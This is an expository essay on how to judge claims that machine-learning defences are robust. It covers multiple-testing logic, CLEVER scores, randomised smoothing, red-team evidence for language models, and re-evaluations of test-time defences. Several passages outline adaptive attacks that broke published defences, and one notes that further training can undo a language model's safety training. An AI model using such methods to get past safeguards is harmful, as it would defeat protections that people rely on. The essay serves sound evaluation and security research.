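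A correction for multiple tests works only if the researcher counts every test. The errors in a defence paper come from attacks that nobody ran, and nobody can count those. Correcting for the number of attacks the researchers did run would make the errors worse, because it would treat each successful attack as weaker evidence. An adversarial example that someone has checked is equally strong evidence however many attacks it took to find it.

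Correction does make sense when a reported success can be false, as with the earlier judge that wrongly reported success in 2% of attempts. Keeping the chance of any false success over 100 attempts to 5% would require an error rate of 0.05% per attempt. Requiring two such judges to both report success would lower the error rate to 0.04% if their mistakes were independent, but real judges tend to share mistakes.

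### What random trials can rule out

A confidence interval around measured robust accuracy covers only sampling error, not the adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

Random trials can, however, set an upper limit on the rate of failures that nobody has seen. If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, it survives *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%.

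That limit applies to whatever random source produced the trials. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 random alterations of a handwritten digit, each changing no pixel by more than the usual 0.3, and none fools the model. Up to 0.3% of the permitted alterations might still fool it. The number of permitted alterations is more than 1,400 digits long, and so is 0.3% of it. An attacker needs only one that works and doesn't have to search at random.

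*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to estimate the probability of much rarer failures. The method starts with, say, 10,000 random inputs and scores each by how close the network comes to failing. It keeps the 1,000 that come closest, copies them until there are 10,000 again, and changes the copies at random without letting any score below the lowest of those 1,000. Each round narrows the search to a region about a tenth as probable, so it takes about nine rounds to reach a failure with a probability of one in a billion.

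The method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties that the network was supposed to have, formal verification had shown that 172 could be violated. The method found violations of all 172 and of none of the other 328. A purely random search with ten billion inputs missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for the method.

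If a network can't fail, the method would run forever, so the researchers stop it when the estimated probability becomes negligible and record a zero. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the cut-off was about 3 in 10^109. If an image had more than 10^1,400 permitted versions and only one was an adversarial example, the probability of failure would be far below that cut-off, and the method would record a zero. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be unsuitable against an effective adversary. It is better suited to failures that arise by chance, where a sufficiently low probability may be acceptable.

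### Estimating a safe distance

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to do without attacks altogether. They proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates how much an image can change before the model's answer might change. Suppose a model scores the correct label 2 points above its nearest rival, and this lead never shrinks by more than 4 points per unit of change anywhere near the image. Then no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 units can overturn the answer. This reasoning would hold against every possible attack if somebody knew the fastest rate at which the lead can shrink near the image.

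CLEVER estimates that slope from samples. It measures the slope at 1,024 random points near the image, keeps the steepest, and repeats this 500 times. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values, the maxima of large samples can follow only three families of distribution. CLEVER fits the 500 maxima with a distribution from the family that has an upper limit, and uses that limit as its estimate of the steepest slope.

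The researchers tested whether the maxima followed this distribution and treated p-values above 0.05 as confirmation, which is the inference Neyman thought rash. With 500 maxima, the test could probably detect a badly wrong shape, but the score depends on the distribution's upper end, which lies beyond every slope in the sample.

Weng and colleagues' own results include clear errors. For one of three large image classifiers, the supposedly safe distance was, on up to 25% of images, larger than an alteration that had already fooled the model. For the other two, this happened on at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small, but any excess means the score is not a lower bound.

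Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example takes an ordinary, vulnerable network and rounds each input pixel to one of a fixed set of values before the network processes it. The output then changes in steps, so the slope is zero at nearly every random point and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

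CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow replies that very steep ramps can replace the jumps in the example. The function then satisfies the theory's assumptions, yet the ramps can be so narrow that random points almost never land on one. Rounding errors in a computer can have a similar effect, and CLEVER does not report when this happens.

CLEVER's designers responded with *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which replaces the useless gradient of a known processing step with an approximation. Adaptive attacks use the same technique. It handles the staircase, but only if the evaluator knows the staircase is there, so the evaluator still has to study the defence and work out what might mislead the measurement.

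### A guarantee with a known error rate

Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, offers a real guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the noise has standard deviation σ, no alteration smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

can change the result of the vote. Here *p*_A is the share of all possible noisy copies that receive the winning label, *p*_B is the share that receive the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

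With only two labels, the proof is fairly simple. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who alters the image moves the cloud. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap. Among classifiers that give the winning label to a share *p*_A of the old cloud, the worst one makes all its mistakes on the side the attacker is moving towards. Even this classifier gives the winning label to more than half of the new cloud until the move reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*_A). Cohen and his co-authors identify the worst classifier with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in the theory of significance tests.

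The proof covers every alteration within the limit, so nobody has to search for attacks. Only the vote shares are unknown, and random sampling estimates them well because they are averages over noise that the defender generates. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. By the 3/*n* rule, *p*_A is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a guaranteed distance of about 1.37.

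The Bonferroni correction works here too. If a researcher certifies 1,000 images this way, up to 5% of the certificates may overstate the guaranteed distance. To keep the chance of any such error to 5%, the researcher needs an error rate of 0.005% per image, which reduces the guaranteed distance from 1.37 to about 1.17. The researcher can make this correction because each image has one certificate, so the certificates are easy to count.

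The guarantee substantially reduces accuracy. The table shows results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using the best noise level for each distance.

| Guaranteed distance | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified | Noise level (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

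These distances are short. A distance of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, and changing all of them by 8, as many threat models allow, is a distance of about 12. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger distance, so a better guarantee would need more information about the classifier. The guarantee assumes an exact vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system counts votes from a limited number of noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues exploited this difference through repeated attempts.

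### What a clean red-team result can show

Developers of language models often test them on a list of harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from security vendor APIsec's research lab, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test that elicits no harmful responses should change a reader's mind. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk within a given budget.

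Suppose a model responds harmfully to either 1% of requests (elevated risk) or 0.5% (acceptable risk). If it responds safely to 520 requests, as many as the popular AdvBench test contains, the odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of (0.995/0.99)^520, or about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.3. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and still twice the lower one, even 100,000 safe responses wouldn't halve the odds.

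The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but many tests use requests built from a few templates. If the 520 requests come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within each group, they provide about as much information as 153 independent requests. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. A model might fail on a type of request that almost never appears in the test but that an attacker would send every time. Kaur accepts that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result sets no limit on harm in real use.

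A successful attack can also count as evidence of a lower failure rate. If the rate of harmful responses is either 1% or 0.5%, a single harmful response among 520 reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 7, because that rate would normally produce about five. This is correct for estimating how often ordinary requests go wrong, but an attacker may need only the one request that worked. For Kaur, whether a model can produce a harmful output at all is a separate question, and one reproduced example can nearly settle it.

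When attackers adapt to the model's responses, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it includes. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would instead break 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5.

When the claim is that no attack exists, a valid campaign can never break an acceptable model. After each failure, the odds that the model is breakable are the previous odds times the campaign's miss rate, as in the earlier calculation for failed searches. Kaur's 90% is only an illustration. Measuring the actual rate requires a positive control, and a new defence might obstruct the campaign in ways that the control does not.

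Separate campaigns may also fail for the same reason. Suppose a defence is breakable and there is an even chance that a team's methods suit it. Each campaign succeeds 90% of the time if they do and 10% of the time if they don't. Five campaigns in a row will then fail about 30% of the time. Treating the campaigns as independent, with an average success rate of 50%, would give a figure of 3%. Five failures are therefore about ten times weaker as evidence against the defence being breakable than they look.

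### If somebody could list the attacks

Bonferroni's reasoning would carry over to attacks if somebody knew how many there were. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who keeps testing a system and repairs every failure found. Suppose *N* attacks might work, and in each round the testers have at least a probability ε of finding any particular attack that still works. An attack goes unfound for *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t*. Adding these probabilities, as in the Bonferroni correction, gives

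probability that any attack remains after *t* rounds ≤ *N* × (1 − ε)^*t*.

With 1,000 attacks and ε = 0.01, 986 rounds reduce this probability to below 5%. A million attacks would need only 1,673 rounds. But the number of attacks matters more than these figures suggest, because ε depends on *N*. If each round uncovers at most one attack, 1,000 working attacks can't all have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being found next. When all 1,000 are equally likely to turn up and each repair fixes only one, finding them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average.

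Broader repairs greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. If the 1,000 attacks belong to ten families of 100, and each repair stops a whole family, the average falls to about 29 rounds. Images have far too many permitted alterations to defend against one by one, so only broader repairs could stop them all.

A computer has checked the proof, so any doubt is about the assumptions. The proof assumes that every repair works and survives later updates, but Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can undo a language model's safety training. A designer may also think a fault is repaired when it is only hidden from one attack. The most important assumption is that every attack has some chance of being discovered. If the testers would never think of an attack, its ε is zero and the bound no longer applies.

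The list of attacks may also keep growing, for example because a model accepts longer conversations. Suppose one new attack becomes possible each day and the defender blocks it the next day. Every attack eventually stops working, but each day an attacker can use the newest one.

### Preregistration

Preregistration is meant to prevent p-hacking. Before they have results, researchers file a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses, which readers can later compare with the published paper. Suppose a researcher plans three independent tests at the 0.05 level but reports only the significant one. Readers can work out from the plan that the chance of at least one false positive was 14%, not 5%.

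Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, argues that this advantage disappears if researchers may depart from the plan. Supporters of preregistration often call it "a plan, not a prison", because data can violate a planned test's assumptions. A researcher might plan to use Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups are equally variable, and switch to Welch's t-test after finding that they aren't. With other data, the researcher might have made a different change. Nobody knows how many tests the procedure includes, so 1 − (1 − α)^*k* can't be calculated.

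Changes to preregistered plans are common. Rubin cites one survey in which 59% of 98 preregistered psychology studies departed from their plans, and another in which 93% of 27 did. Forbidding changes would in theory restore the error rate, but some studies would have to use tests that don't suit their data. Rubin thinks preregistration is most useful where researchers are very confident of their assumptions, as in industrial quality control.

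Rubin is right that an adjustable plan has no exact error rate, but readers can still learn from one. If a researcher would use only Student's or Welch's test, the false-positive rate can't exceed the sum of their two rates, about 10%, and it will usually be much closer to 5% because the tests tend to agree. Without a plan, the researcher might also have changed the outcome, the exclusions and the sample size. A plan that rules out most of these options leaves less room for p-hacking, and readers can judge whether each departure from it was reasonable.

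Rubin also argues that preregistration doesn't improve severity as the philosopher Karl Popper defined it. Popper's measure compares how probable the evidence is with and without the hypothesis, given what researchers already know. It doesn't depend on how the researcher chose the evidence or the hypothesis. Adversarial examples fit this view quite well, since anyone can check one without knowing how the attacker found it. But the value of a failed search for adversarial examples does depend on how people searched.

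### Fixing the attack in advance

The obvious equivalent of preregistration is to choose the attacks before building the defence. An author who did this couldn't pick a weak attack because it gave a good result, or drop one that broke the defence. But the author also couldn't use anything learned from the defence to design the attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tuned existing attacks, including their default settings, only against existing defences. A new defence may therefore stop these attacks without being robust.

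Designers can also tune a defence to a fixed attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a model with the same attack it was trained on probably overstates its robustness, even if that attack was the strongest available when training began.

AutoAttack, the most widely used fixed set, reduces some of these problems. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks that need no tuning. Two follow the gradient, using different measures of the model's error. The third looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Researchers can't weaken the test by choosing a bad step size, and a defence that misleads one attack may still fall to another.

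Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, show where a fixed set fails. They re-examined nine defences that change the image or the model during classification, for example by trying to clean the image first. The table gives results for five of them on small colour photographs, with an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The last column shows the same classifier's accuracy under attack without the defence.

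| What the defence does | Reported | Re-measured | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the image to make the model more confident in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Cleans the image with an image-generating model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Adds a layer designed to settle back after small disturbances | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Cleans the image using a detector of adversarial examples | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
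| Alters the image until two edited copies get similar answers | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

All nine papers overstated their defence's robustness. Four of the defences made an already robust model less robust, and all nine took between 2 and 518 times as long as the model alone to classify an image.

Some of the original evaluations had used AutoAttack in a way that weakened it. They ran it on the classifier without its defence, then tested the defended version on the resulting images. But when AutoAttack fails to fool a model, by default it discards its attempt and returns the original image. The undefended classifier was already fairly robust, so most of the images were unaltered, and the defended model got many of them right. For the defence with the extra layer, accuracy was 60.9% when AutoAttack was used this way. One of AutoAttack's own gradient-following methods was strong enough to reduce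 this to 52.2% once it was set to return its best attempt even after a failure.

The most effective attack also varied from defence to defence. For the last defence in the table, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradient over the intermediate images produced during cleaning, so that every stage moved towards a wrong answer. The designers of a standard attack could hardly have anticipated this. RobustBench, the public ranking of defended models, avoids the problem by excluding models with useless gradients, random choices or optimisation during classification. A fixed set of attacks can therefore give reliable comparisons, partly because the organisers restrict which defences they rank.

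Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold unpublished sets of harmful requests so that designers can't tune a model to the test. However, the requests still don't adapt to the model.

### Fixing everything except the attack

A defence's author can commit to several things in advance without restricting the attacker, including the threat model. If an author claims robustness to changes of up to 8, then lowers the limit to 4 after an attack succeeds, the published claim looks as though it had survived every test. Setting the limit in advance prevents this and also stops attackers from claiming success with larger changes.

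The threat model should also specify what the defender may keep secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't discover it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each image meets both conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

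Authors can also fix the scoring in advance, including the test images, the number of attempts and, for language models, the judge. These choices correspond to the outcomes and exclusions in a preregistered experiment. Authors can make them without seeing the defence, and the choices affect whether a result is a fluke.

A minimum budget is also useful, though a maximum would defeat the purpose by limiting the search for attacks. An author could promise to run AutoAttack where it applies and then spend at least two weeks on adaptive attacks. The author could still try anything, but would find it harder to stop as soon as the results look good.

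But a budget measures only effort, and attacks also differ in skill. One of the nine defences adjusts a network's internal signals as it classifies an image. Its designers thought an adaptive attack was infeasible. When Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence, its accuracy was 34.5% against a 20-step attack aimed at the undefended network. An attack with the same number of steps that took the adjustments into account reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a better search method reduced it to 5.6%. Doubling the number of steps in the original attack might have achieved very little.

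An outside attacker brings different ideas and has no stake in the defence's success. Better statistics can't remove the conflict of interest, and Kaur considers independent evaluation the only remedy. But outsiders have their own incentives. An academic who breaks a defence has something to publish, which encourages effort but may also encourage attacks that violate the threat model. A company that pays for its own evaluation may prefer an evaluator who finds little. Invalid attacks are the easier problem to deal with, because anyone can check a reported success against the threat model.

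Outsiders' failures are harder to learn from. If a skilled attacker spends a month on a defence and gives up, there is usually no paper, so readers never find out that the defence survived. Researchers who do publish their failures might do so only for certain defences. An outside attacker could instead agree, before starting, to publish the methods tried, the time spent and the result, whatever it is.
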